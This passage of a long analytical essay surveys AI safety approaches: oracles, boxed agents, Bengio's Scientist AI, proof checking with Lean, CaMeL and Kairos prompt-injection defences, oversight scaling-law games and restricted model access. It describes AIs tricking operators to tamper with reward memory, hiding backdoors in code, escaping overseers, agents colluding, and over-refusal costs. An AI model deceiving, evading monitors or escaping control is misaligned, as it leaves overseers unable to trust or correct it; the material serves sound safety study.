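The question must also have an answer that a machine can check later. A machine can check whether a bank survived the year. It can check whether a treatment works only if somebody tries the treatment when the system erases the answer. Software will never be able to settle whether a proposed constitution is fair. Even when questions can be checked, the oracle learns only from erased answers, so if the system erases 1 percent of them, the oracle gets feedback on only that 1 percent. Erasing more answers would help it learn faster but leave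 people with fewer to use.

### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but makes the oracle choose from a list of k answers that the developer has already judged to be safe. A short list makes it hard for the oracle to blackmail anyone, because one choice from k answers carries at most log₂(k) bits of information. A yes/no answer carries at most one bit, a list of 32 answers allows five, and a list of 1,024 allows ten.

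Because people see the answers, they can judge them afterwards, so they can ask some vaguer questions. For example, a funder might ask which of 32 research projects is the most promising. The funder could pay for the oracle's choice and for another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The funder's assessment can be entirely subjective.

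Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers does not prevent the bank run, however. Even if the only choices are "survive" and "fail", "fail" still scores highest when people read the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking this kind of oracle only questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle gives one. The bank question does not pass that test, because "survive" is the better forecast if the oracle stays silent and "fail" is the better one if it answers. The central bank can apply the test only if it already knows roughly how depositors would react.

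The limit also applies to each answer separately, so a series of safe answers could add up to a dangerous one. To prevent that, the oracle's reward must depend only on its next answer. Using several oracles raises the same problem. Suppose a developer considers messages of up to five bits safe and asks a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires ten bits. Two oracles could supply five bits each, but if nobody can check the first half of the answer until the second half arrives, together they could produce a harmful ten-bit message. The developer would need to check, reward and shut down the first oracle before starting the second.

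### An agent whose rewards stop at the door

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a reward-maximizing agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and awards it points. Pressing the button that opens the room's only door ends the episode before the door moves, and the agent earns zero for any remaining steps in the episode.

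The agent picks its actions to maximize reward within the current episode. Nothing it does can affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has already received all the reward it is seeking. Taking over the world would therefore be useless to it, even if it knew exactly how. This makes the agent an exception to the premise of most arguments that a capable AI would seek power, which is that power helps with almost any goal.

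Cohen and colleagues found a loophole in their own argument. The points the operator types are stored as numbers in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the agent's experience fits equally well with the belief that its reward is what the operator typed and the belief that its reward is whatever the memory contains. An agent that held the second belief might trick the operator into starting something outside the room that would later alter the memory.

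Their fix is to bias the agent towards models of the world that use little memory during an episode. They assume that representing the room and the outside world together takes more memory than representing the room alone, so the bias should rule out models in which outside events affect the reward. Given that assumption, they prove that an agent with a strong enough bias will probably settle on a harmless model and keep it. The proof covers only the long run, not early episodes. The evidence for the assumption is also thin. It comes from a public benchmark on which the better agents tended to use more memory in larger environments. Nobody could run the algorithm as written, because it would have to simulate the entire world and a great many alternatives.

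The bank example shows a more practical limitation. The boxed agent would have no reason to start a run, but it would also have little reason to forecast correctly. The operator has to award the points before leaving the room, months before anybody knows whether the bank survived, so the operator can only reward a convincing forecast. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that operators who discover a faulty answer could ask the agent in a later episode for the best argument against its next answer. They regard deception by the boxed agent as a nuisance that people can fix by trial and error. That may be right about an agent with no ambitions outside the room, but a wrong answer about a bank or a vaccine can do a lot of damage once the operator acts on it.

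### An AI trained to have no goals

All of these designs accept that the AI may be trying to maximize something, and are set up so that harming people doesn't help it do so. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would rather train an AI that isn't trying to achieve anything. In the 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals. Their "Scientist AI" would be intelligent, but it could affect the world only by returning probabilities, and they designed its training to leave it without goals.

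The system has two parts. A world model generates theories of cause and effect that might explain the data, and weights each theory by how well it fits and how short its description is. Each extra bit in the description halves a theory's initial weight, so a theory that needs 10 extra bits starts out 1,024 times less likely. An inference machine then estimates the probability that a possible answer to a question is true, averaging over the theories.

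If two theories explain the troubled bank's accounts equally well, and one implies a 35 percent chance of failure and the other 5 percent, the inference machine should report 20 percent. A conventionally trained network might settle on one theory more or less by accident and very confidently report 5 percent. This difference matters most when one plausible theory predicts a disaster and another doesn't.

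The design also separates facts from claims. If a bank's chairman announces that the bank is sound, the data records only that he said so. The bank's soundness is then one possible explanation for the announcement, and the chairman's wish to calm investors is another. A language model that learns by imitating text doesn't separate the two, and may pick up the habits of people who write with an agenda.

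Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why training should leave no goals behind:

- Training uses a fixed set of data and changes only the AI's own parameters. It never rewards an answer for what happened after somebody read it.
- For a given set of data and starting assumptions, each question has a single correct probability, so the AI has no freedom to choose an answer for its effects.
- The AI starts afresh with every question and carries no memory from one to the next, which makes it hard to pursue a long plan.
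- A theory with a hidden agenda would be longer and would probably predict the data less well, and both would count against it.

Some of these reasons are weaker in practice than in principle. A perfectly trained AI would report the single correct probability, but real networks only approximate it. If a question contradicts the data, it has no correct probability, so the AI could give any answer. This can undermine one of the proponents' own safeguards, which is to ask what would happen if the AI's output had no influence on the world. If the data makes that scenario impossible, the safeguard fails. For that case, they suggest having a second copy of the AI judge whether releasing the answer would be harmful.

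Bengio founded an organization called LawZero to build the system. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, he launched it in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. A year later, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turned the case for safety into a theorem:

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

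If we draw predictors at random and group them by how well they meet the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. As a made-up example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

They expect R to be tiny because a predictor could only cause the harms they have in mind by underestimating the danger consistently across many related questions, which random errors almost never do. They expect C to be modest because training contains no signal about consequences that could steer it towards dangerous predictors.

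The second expectation is the debatable one. Some researchers worry that training a network to predict very well could produce an internal process that pursues its own goals, even though nobody rewarded it for having any. If such a process helped with prediction, training might favour it and C could be large. Bengio and colleagues reply that the process would have to show up in the AI's stated explanations or produce a coordinated pattern of errors, which training penalizes. They also concede that a network might hold beliefs it never puts into words. The theorem doesn't settle the matter, since it assumes a bound on C.

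The 2026 argument is theoretical, and part of the design is still a specification. The software that separates facts from claims, for example, has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm. The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of any agent built on top of the predictor.

### Using an oracle to check agents

Bengio and colleagues expect companies to build agents anyway, so they also propose Scientist AI as a guardrail. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and ordinary software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a set limit. They say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent might find harmful actions that the guardrail doesn't recognize.

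The guardrail can also check the oracle's answers. In the 2026 version, the software compares the odds of harm if it releases an answer with the odds if it withholds it. Publishing "fail" would raise the odds that the bank collapses from 1:4 to 9:1, a 36-fold increase, and a reasonably strict limit would block that answer. When either of two forecasts would come true if published, such as 20 percent and 90 percent, code outside the predictor picks one by a written rule that people can audit. This is a sensible way to handle self-fulfilling forecasts, but it requires somebody to decide in advance which outcomes count as harmful.

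Training a Scientist AI from scratch will take time, so the 2025 plan starts with a guardrail made by adjusting an existing frontier model. This is much more practical, but most of the argument that a Scientist AI would have no goals doesn't apply to it, because developers trained today's models to imitate people and to produce answers that people approve of. Bengio and colleagues blame these methods for unwanted goals.

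### Turning an oracle back into an agent

Somebody can also build an agent out of an AI that only answers questions. A short program could ask the AI what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. Bengio and colleagues say a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent this way, deliberately or by accident.

The oracle inside the loop still has no memory between questions and can only answer them, but the program keeps a record, includes it in the next question, and acts on every answer within seconds. The program's user supplies the goal. If that goal is hard to achieve, the most effective plans may include acquiring money or computing power or avoiding shutdown, so the worries about agents apply again even if the oracle has no preference about the outcome.

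Coding agents already use this kind of loop. A coding agent is largely a language model and a program that runs what the model writes, and commercial demand for such agents is strong. The loop also removes the person who was supposed to read the answer first, and that person's review was one of the main reasons to prefer an oracle. Bengio and colleagues would use guardrails to refuse dangerous requests and security measures to control who can use the system. They don't believe technical measures are enough, so they also call for legislation and international treaties.

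### Advice that reaches both sides

Even if an oracle has no goals and its users never automate it, it has to give its answers to somebody. A person who asks what tactics a hostile colleague might use could be the target or the colleague. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues proved in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (October 2026) that there are limits to even a clever AI's ability to find an answer that helps only the target.

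In one model, a defender and an attacker compete, and whatever one side gains, the other loses. Each side has a best strategy, which may involve choosing at random among several moves. In a large contest, it can be very hard to work out either strategy from scratch. But in almost all such contests, anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can find the attacker's by solving a set of linear equations, which is much easier.

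It follows that if the attacker and defender see the same advice from the AI, and that advice always tells the defender enough to work out her best strategy, then the attacker can always work out his too. The proof assumes that the attacker is at least as good at calculation as the defender. The result is interesting only if the attacker couldn't have found his strategy without the advice, which depends on a conjecture about which problems computers can split into many parts and solve at the same time.

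Shared advice can be useless even when nobody has to calculate anything. In one example, a treasure lies in one of two places, and two players who guess the same place split it. Without advice, each player gets half of the treasure on average. If the AI tells only one player, the defender, where it is, her average share rises to three quarters. If it tells both, each gets half again.

A well-meaning AI can leave a defender worse off than no AI. In another of their examples, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker can't tell which. Without an AI, the attacker makes a minor attack, which leaves the defender with a payoff of 2. An AI that knows the truth and can prove it publicly reveals strength whenever it can, because that deters the attack and raises the payoff to 3. But the attacker can then treat silence as a sign of weakness and respond with a major attack,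 which leaves the defender with −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. Depositors might reason the same way about an oracle that certified sound banks, and start a run on any bank it declined to discuss.

These results concern who benefits from advice, so they apply to an oracle however honest it is. But the theorem is about complete conflict and advice good enough to find a perfect strategy. Most questions people would ask an oracle involve neither, so the results don't show that every useful answer is equally useful to an attacker. An AI can also choose what to reveal. In one example, revealing everything gives the defender an average payoff of one half, while revealing only the facts that favour her raises it to three quarters.

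Mattsson and colleagues also consider dropping the requirement that both sides see the same advice. An AI could ask follow-up questions that a genuine target would find easy to answer, although a patient attacker could learn to imitate the target. A developer could instead vet users in advance, as some companies already do when they first release their most capable models.

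## The case for passing an AI's work through other systems

Vetting users keeps an AI's advice from some people who would misuse it, but it doesn't help the others judge whether the advice is good. Advocates of intermediaries want a powerful AI to reach the world only through simpler or better understood systems. People would then need to trust the intermediary, but not the AI behind it.

The case rests on the fact that checking work is often easier than doing it. A hard Sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute without having to trust the person who filled it in. If people could check an AI's work that way, its aims would matter much less. Advocates often add that an AI should receive authority in stages, starting with work that is easy to undo.

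### Letting through only what carries a proof

A proof checker is a program that reads a mathematical argument step by step and accepts it only if every step follows from fixed rules. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want powerful AIs to act on the world only through checkers like this. Their procedure has four steps:

1. People write a specification, which states in formal logic what a program must and must not do. An AI may help, but people decide.
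2. An AI writes the program, together with a proof that it meets the specification.
3. The checker, which no AI is allowed to write, examines the proof.
4. The hardware runs the program only if the proof passes.

The checker can be very small. The one for Metamath, a language for formal proofs, is 300 lines long, so a programmer could read all of it in an afternoon. No AI, however clever, can write a valid proof of a false statement. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the rule to machines, so that a DNA synthesizer, for example, wouldn't start without a proof that the job was safe. They expect most programs that pass won't be neural networks, which are too messy to prove much about. Instead, neural networks would discover useful methods, and AI would then turn those methods into ordinary software.

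They also argue that only a proof can guarantee safety. A theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel implies that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. A capable AI might find that way. But even if a proof exists, it could be too long for anyone to find. The theorem also applies only to the system as someone has described it.

A program that affects the physical world needs a description of that world. One that sets insulin doses, for example, needs facts about people, while one that sorts names does not. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) therefore combines three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs change the world, a safety specification defines which changes are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI stays within the specification or puts an upper limit on the chance that it won't.

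*Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that formal verification hasn't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* doubts that anybody can show this, since physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules and measurements of the starting conditions are too poor.

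Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least requires writing them down. A model can also include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe in the model over 100 steps is actually safe at least 90 percent of the time. Over 1,000 steps, the guarantee falls to 37 percent. They also argue that if an AI can predict the world well enough to carry out a complicated and dangerous plan, then good enough world models must be possible. This last argument is less convincing, because an attacker has to predict the effects of only the plan it chooses, while a verifier has to cover every plan the AI might choose.

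### Mathematics as a working example

The approach already works in pure mathematics, which needs no world model. Mathematicians use a program called Lean to write theorems and proofs as code. According to *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a set of university lecture notes, a core of roughly two thousand lines rechecks every finished proof, so the AI that wrote the proof doesn't need to be reliable. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as an answer to mathematicians' inability to personally check every result, a "trust bottleneck" that existed long before AI.

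In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its next model had solved ten open problems, each with a Lean certificate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. In October it posted 722 mathematics papers. About 45 percent came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from Xena, a project that teaches mathematicians to use Lean. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

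This is probably the best existing example of getting useful work from an AI without having to trust it. A reader can check whether a theorem is true without knowing the model's goals.

Xena recommends several tests before anyone relies on Lean code that an AI wrote, partly because Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let it accept a false proof. A second checker helps catch such errors, and Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), notes in *Lean* that people can export its proofs and check them independently.

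No checker can verify that the theorem is the one people wanted. According to a passage from the Xena post quoted by the Mastodon account theHigherGeometer (2026), 290 OpenAI theorems have Lean code, but in about 38 of those cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI never said otherwise. So a person has to read the statement, though that is far less work than reading the proof.

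A correct result can also be harmful. If an AI proved that a widely used code for protecting bank transfers was easy to break, the checker would rightly accept the proof.

### Why most tasks have no specification

Unlike "Prove this theorem," most requests are not complete specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. People disagree about what counts as harm. Whether advice does harm also depends on many facts about the person who follows it, so the rule needs a very detailed world model. Even a perfect model of physics wouldn't settle whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on what is inside human cells. A developer could instead forbid advice the AI believes to be harmful, but that requires a reliable way to read its beliefs.

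The usual substitute is something easier to measure. A hospital might require that an AI's plans reduce the number of patients who come back within a month. An AI could satisfy that rule by treating people better or by discouraging them from returning. A more capable AI is more likely to find ways to meet the measure without doing what the hospital wanted.

A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* complains that advocates say the approach suits closed, well-understood problems when they discuss its feasibility, but that all advanced AI needs it when they discuss its importance. That seems fair, but some closed problems are valuable. Dalrymple and colleagues give the examples of logins that nobody can pass without the right credentials and chips that work only in permitted places.

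One of the main funders, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has moved in that direction. It started a programme in 2024, hoping to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind verified checks. Two years later the programme's director, Ammann, judged in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools, and made cybersecurity its initial focus. ARIA (2025) had explained that power grids and water systems now rely on internet connections that attackers can reach. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme is putting £22 million into eight projects on proofs for production software and hardware.

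Unlike a checkpoint around a single AI, the narrower goal also helps protect against AIs that other organizations run without limits, because a power station with verified software is harder for any AI to attack. But Ammann notes that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people have to read those very carefully.

### Keeping the planner away from untrusted text

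An assistant that handles email has no complete specification, but its designers can still block prompt injection, a common failure in which the assistant follows instructions that a stranger has put in an email or a web page. This can happen because language models don't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from other text they read.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, divides the work between two models. Suppose a user writes, "Pay the plumber's latest invoice." A planning model sees only this request. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes the payment. A second model reads the invoice and fills in the two values but can't take any action. Before the payment, ordinary software checks where each value came from. It might block a payment to an account number that appears only in an email. If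 the invoice contains a line telling the assistant to forward the user's messages, the messages aren't forwarded, because the program has no such step and the model that read the line can't add one.

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tested the defence CaMeL on a benchmark with 97 simulated tasks, such as banking and office work, and 629 attempted injections. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, attacks succeeded 47.0 percent of the time without a defence and 0.2 percent with CaMeL. But the share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 82.7 to 38.0 percent. Task completion fell by about as much with a second agent, Qwen3.6-35B.

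Part of the loss comes from fixing the plan in advance. If the user asks an assistant to do whatever the plumber's letter recommends, a planner without access to the letter can't write the program. For this reason, Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of a second benchmark, whose tasks were more open-ended.

### What it costs to refuse when in doubt

Hempel and colleagues built Kairos, an intermediary that can postpone decisions about an agent's actions. The agent works inside a virtual machine, and Kairos monitors the files and network requests that cross the machine's boundary. A written policy allows an action if the information that determines what it does, such as a message's recipient, comes from a trusted source, and if any sensitive data is going to a destination permitted to receive it. When Kairos can't confirm that an action meets both conditions, it holds the action and, where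 possible, lets the agent continue with a temporary copy of its files. A judge, which was another language model in the tests, later reviews what the agent did next and either releases or discards the action.

To find out what postponing adds, they also ran a strict version that refused every doubtful action.

| Arrangement, with GPT-4.1 as the agent | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
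|---|---|---|
| No defence | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| Kairos, with a judge for doubtful actions | 2.7% | 85.1% |
| Kairos, refusing every doubtful action | no measurable difference from 2.7% | 42.7% |

Refusing when in doubt halved the agent's usefulness without measurably improving security. Usefulness fell this much even though the policy alone approved 83 percent of the agent's actions on harmless tasks, because one refusal can ruin a whole task. If each action independently had an 83 percent chance of approval, a task that needed four actions would have all of them approved only 47 percent of the time.

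The judge seems worth using. It wrongly refused only one action across all the harmless tasks, and consulting it increased the text the models had to process by 17.7 percent. These results come from single runs with older models, and nobody was present to approve blocked actions. In real use, a person could rescue some of the refused tasks, provided they actually read the requests.

The judge is also a new target, since it has to read the same untrusted text as the agent. When an attacker rewrote each injection over several rounds, 8.8 percent succeeded against Kairos, compared with 52.4 percent against an undefended agent. Postponing also leaves more open-ended tasks unfinished. With attacks under way, agents completed 37.1 percent of these tasks with Kairos and 55.5 percent without it.

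Nothing can leave the virtual machine without Kairos's approval, whether the agent is following a stranger's instructions, misaligned or simply mistaken. Those approvals are less reliable when the agent is misaligned, because the policy depends on the agent not disguising where its information came from. Hempel and colleagues also exclude harm that comes from the agent's answer alone, so Kairos mostly reduces harm from actions that cross the virtual machine's boundary, rather than harm from people acting on the agent's advice.

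### Granting authority in stages

Kairos evaluates actions one at a time. Several other frameworks from 2026 address how much authority an agent should start with and how much of it the agent may pass on to other agents.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes giving an agent standing permission for routine, low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse, provided it has suitable credentials, such as a safety certificate or a good enough reputation. The agent automatically loses its permissions if it stops meeting the required standard. An agent that is good at a task may be bad at judging other agents, so it may need an outside verifier's approval before it delegates the task.

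Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, add that authority should expire and that its scope should narrow as it passes from one agent to the next. Suppose a company gives an agent £2,000 to arrange a trip by Friday. The agent could give a hotel-booking agent £600 to use by Wednesday, but not £3,000 or access to the company's email. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes each grant as a digital credential that names the agent, the human owner who is responsible for it, and the period the grant covers. The owner can cancel the grant early.

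These rules limit the damage from a single bad agent and make it easier to find out who authorized what. They don't show whether the work is any good, since the hotel agent could stay within its £600 limit and still book a hotel in the wrong city.

Promoting an AI based on its reputation also assumes that it will behave the same way when the stakes rise. That is reasonable for an AI that makes honest mistakes, since an agent that has handled 10,000 small refunds correctly is probably competent with refunds. But a misaligned AI that wanted a larger role would also have reason to handle the small refunds perfectly. Expanding an AI's authority in stages is therefore safest when the checks get stricter as its authority grows, whereas people usually check employees less as they come to trust them.

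### Splitting a task into parts that people can judge

Some work is too large for anyone to check whole. If an engineer asks an AI for the biggest risks in a hundred-page design, reading the design and judging the answer could take days. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to train an AI on such questions without anyone having to judge a complete answer. They call it iterated amplification:

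1. A person breaks the question into smaller ones, such as what happens if a particular pump fails.
2. Copies of the current AI answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The developer trains the AI to give that combined answer directly.
5. The person starts again with the improved AI, which can now handle larger pieces.

At first the AI's answers are useless, so the person can answer only questions that are easy enough to handle alone. The AI learns to answer those, and with its help the person can then answer slightly harder ones, and so on. The person decides which questions to ask the AI and how to combine its answers. A second model learns to imitate these decisions to save the person's time.

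Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial problems, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. The AI learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

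Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, however, that these experiments don't show whether people can split up real tasks, because a hand-written program did the splitting. Finding a shortest route is easy to divide into smaller problems, but the risks in an engineering design often come from two parts that are safe separately and dangerous together. A person who never asks about the combination won't hear about it. The method also relies on copies of one AI, so the same mistake could appear in several answers and look like independent agreement.

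### When the overseer is weaker than the AI

Like Bengio's guardrail, an intermediary that uses judgment can fail if it is weaker than the AI it oversees. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how much a gap in ability matters by having language models play four games against each other. One side, the Guard, tried to catch or stop the other, the Houdini.

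They rated the players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. The Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where G and H are the two players' ratings at that game. Equal ratings give the Guard an even chance, and a Houdini rated 400 points higher leaves it about a 9 percent chance.

Engels and colleagues also estimated how skill at each game rises with general ability, using a public ranking of chatbots as a rough measure of general ability. The pattern varied by game. In the debates, judges with more general ability did better, but general ability didn't help debaters mislead them. When the Houdini had to hide a fault in a computer program, general ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard.

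They used these trends to calculate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger in general ability. The calculation allows for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing two AIs argue | 51.7% |
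| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberately hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Success generally falls further as the gap widens.

Nesting can help, but every stage has to succeed. If each of three stages succeeds 90 percent of the time, all three succeed only 73 percent of the time. Risk accumulates in a similar way over successive generations of AI. If each new generation carried a 10 percent chance that people permanently lost control, the chance that they still had control would fall below one half after seven generations.

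The games are simple, the models misbehaved because they were instructed to, and the percentages come from fitted trend lines, not from direct tests of nested oversight. Engels and colleagues also warn that real stages of oversight may depend on one another, so 9.4 percent is not a reliable estimate of the odds of containing a real AI. The differences between games are more useful, because they suggest that a developer can choose forms of oversight in which a stronger overseer gains more than a stronger adversary does. A proof checker is an extreme case, since it doesn't get any worse when the AI gets smarter.

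### Why three checks may be little better than one

A developer whose checks are imperfect will want every output to pass several of them. If three checks each miss 10 percent of harmful outputs and fail independently, together they miss only 0.1 percent.

Now suppose that a shared weakness lets 5 percent of harmful outputs past all three checks, perhaps because the checks are language models that learned from much the same text. Each check still misses 10 percent overall, so a developer who tested them separately would not notice the overlap. Outside the shared 5 percent, each check misses about 5.3 percent of harmful outputs, and the chance that all three miss the same one is tiny, so the combined miss rate is about 5.01 percent. This is about 50 times the 0.1 percent expected if the checks failed independently, and it results from the same kind of common-cause failure that undermines stacked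 layers of isolation.

| Number of checks | Missed per 100,000 harmful outputs, if failures are independent | Missed per 100,000, if 5% fool every check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 5,263 |
| 3 | 100 | 5,014 |
| 5 | 1 | 5,000 |

When the checks share a weakness, the second removes nearly half of the remaining harm and later checks remove almost none, but every check also refuses some harmless work. If each one refuses 5 percent of harmless outputs, independently of the rest, three checks together refuse 14 percent and five refuse 23 percent.

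Checks, like barriers, should differ in kind. Dalrymple and colleagues mention self-driving cars that look for obstacles with a camera, radar and laser sensors. Fog that blocks the camera's view affects the radar much less. For an AI agent, a proof checker, a fixed list of permitted destinations and a human reviewer are likely to fail for different reasons. Three copies of one language model would probably fail for the same reasons. They may also communicate with each other, as agents that were supposed to work separately did in a 2026 incident at OpenAI.

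A developer can estimate the shared weakness only by running all the checks on the same harmful examples and counting how many get past every one. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.1 percent of harmful examples would get past all the checks, the developer would need to test about 3,000 and have at least one check catch each of them. The examples would also have to resemble what a misaligned AI would actually try, and the people writing them face the same difficulty as red teams do with very capable systems.

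## The case for limiting which organizations can use or test it

A developer that writes the tests for its own model loses money if the model fails them, which is one reason to let outsiders do the testing. The developer also has to decide who may use the model and how much users and testers may learn about how it works.

### Lending the tool and keeping the blueprint

A developer can publish a model's weights, so that anyone can download and run it, or keep the model on its own servers and let people send it requests. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) named and defended the second approach. Structured access controls how people interact with a model. It aims to stop them from using the model harmfully, and from escaping the restrictions by altering the model or building their own version. Shevlane compares it to a keycard that opens only certain rooms in a building.

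His main argument is that nobody can publish only the harmless part of a technology. The owner of a medical record can disclose one fact and withhold another, but anyone who knows enough to run a model can use it for any purpose, good or bad. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate any replies unless they found a substitute for that code online, which gave them full use of the model.

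A developer that runs the model itself can vet users, cap their requests, watch for abuse and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. It can also set different rules for different uses. With GPT-3, an early language model, OpenAI treated extracting keywords as generally safe, banned spam, and judged tools for writing social media posts case by case. The developer can later withdraw a feature that proves risky, which it couldn't do if people had already downloaded the model.

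These controls have small gaps. For example, a user can train a rival model on the answers, which is one reason to cap requests. The controls also make independent research harder, because outsiders can't examine the model's internals. Shevlane suggests that researchers could send the developer a program that analyses the model, and the developer could run it and return the results.

Restricting access further, to selected partners, reduces the number of organizations that have to be trustworthy. Suppose, for illustration, that each one has an independent 1 percent chance per year of letting its access fall into the wrong hands. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 11 percent with 12 organizations, 39 percent with 50, and nearly 100 percent with 1,000. The kind of access they have also matters, because the developer can cancel a stolen password but can't stop stolen weights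 from working.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic used this approach for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic wanted to give the people who repair software a head start over attackers, so it withheld the model from general release and set up Project Glasswing to share it with selected partners. According to Anthropic's announcement, the partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model defensively, to search their own products and open-source software for flaws.

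Anthropic reported that the search found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Repairs have been much slower. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). About 4 percent of these had been fixed. Even if the maintainers had made all 217 repairs in a single month, they would need another 22 months at that pace to clear the rest.

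The count may understate the progress on repairs. A ledger can lag behind the repairs, and it counts a trivial flaw the same as one that would let an attacker into a bank. Partners may also have fixed flaws in their own products without listing them. Still, a head start reduces risk only to the extent that people use it to make repairs, and there seem to be too few people who can write, test and install them. A list of thousands of unrepaired flaws would also be valuable to a thief.

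Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for anyone to download, argues for open, shared defence. His argument has merit, because a small hospital faces many of the same attackers as a large bank but is much less likely to be on a list of partners. With an open model, the hospital's staff could check their own systems without asking a supplier for permission, and no supplier could later withdraw the tool. Hugging Face also has direct experience of the problem, since OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked it in 2026.

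A general release would give attackers the model on the same day as defenders. The backlog of 4,866 flaws in VulnCheck's figures is a reason to let more people help with repairs, but equally a reason to worry about giving everyone a tool that can find those flaws again. The restriction is probably worth having for a few months while the partners fix the worst problems, but it becomes less useful as open-weight models catch up.

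In a plan published in April 2026, OpenAI rejected both unrestricted release and confinement to a few organizations. This suggests something like the tiers Shevlane described, in which users who can show who they are and what they need get more access than the general public. Such tiers would give the hospital access. But in the invented example above, growing from 50 organizations to 1,000 made a lapse nearly certain, so a developer that vets users on this scale has to notice misuse and cancel accounts quickly.

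### Judges who do not profit from the answer

Outside testers are a check on the developer. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, but such testing is usually short and depends heavily on the company. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks. It also had ten business days of access to run a few tests of its own. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

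Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before release comes too late. (Apollo studies whether AI systems secretly work against their developers.) A company's own staff may use a model long before the public can, and a misaligned model could do serious damage by then, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model, and outsiders can't learn about those by questioning the finished model.

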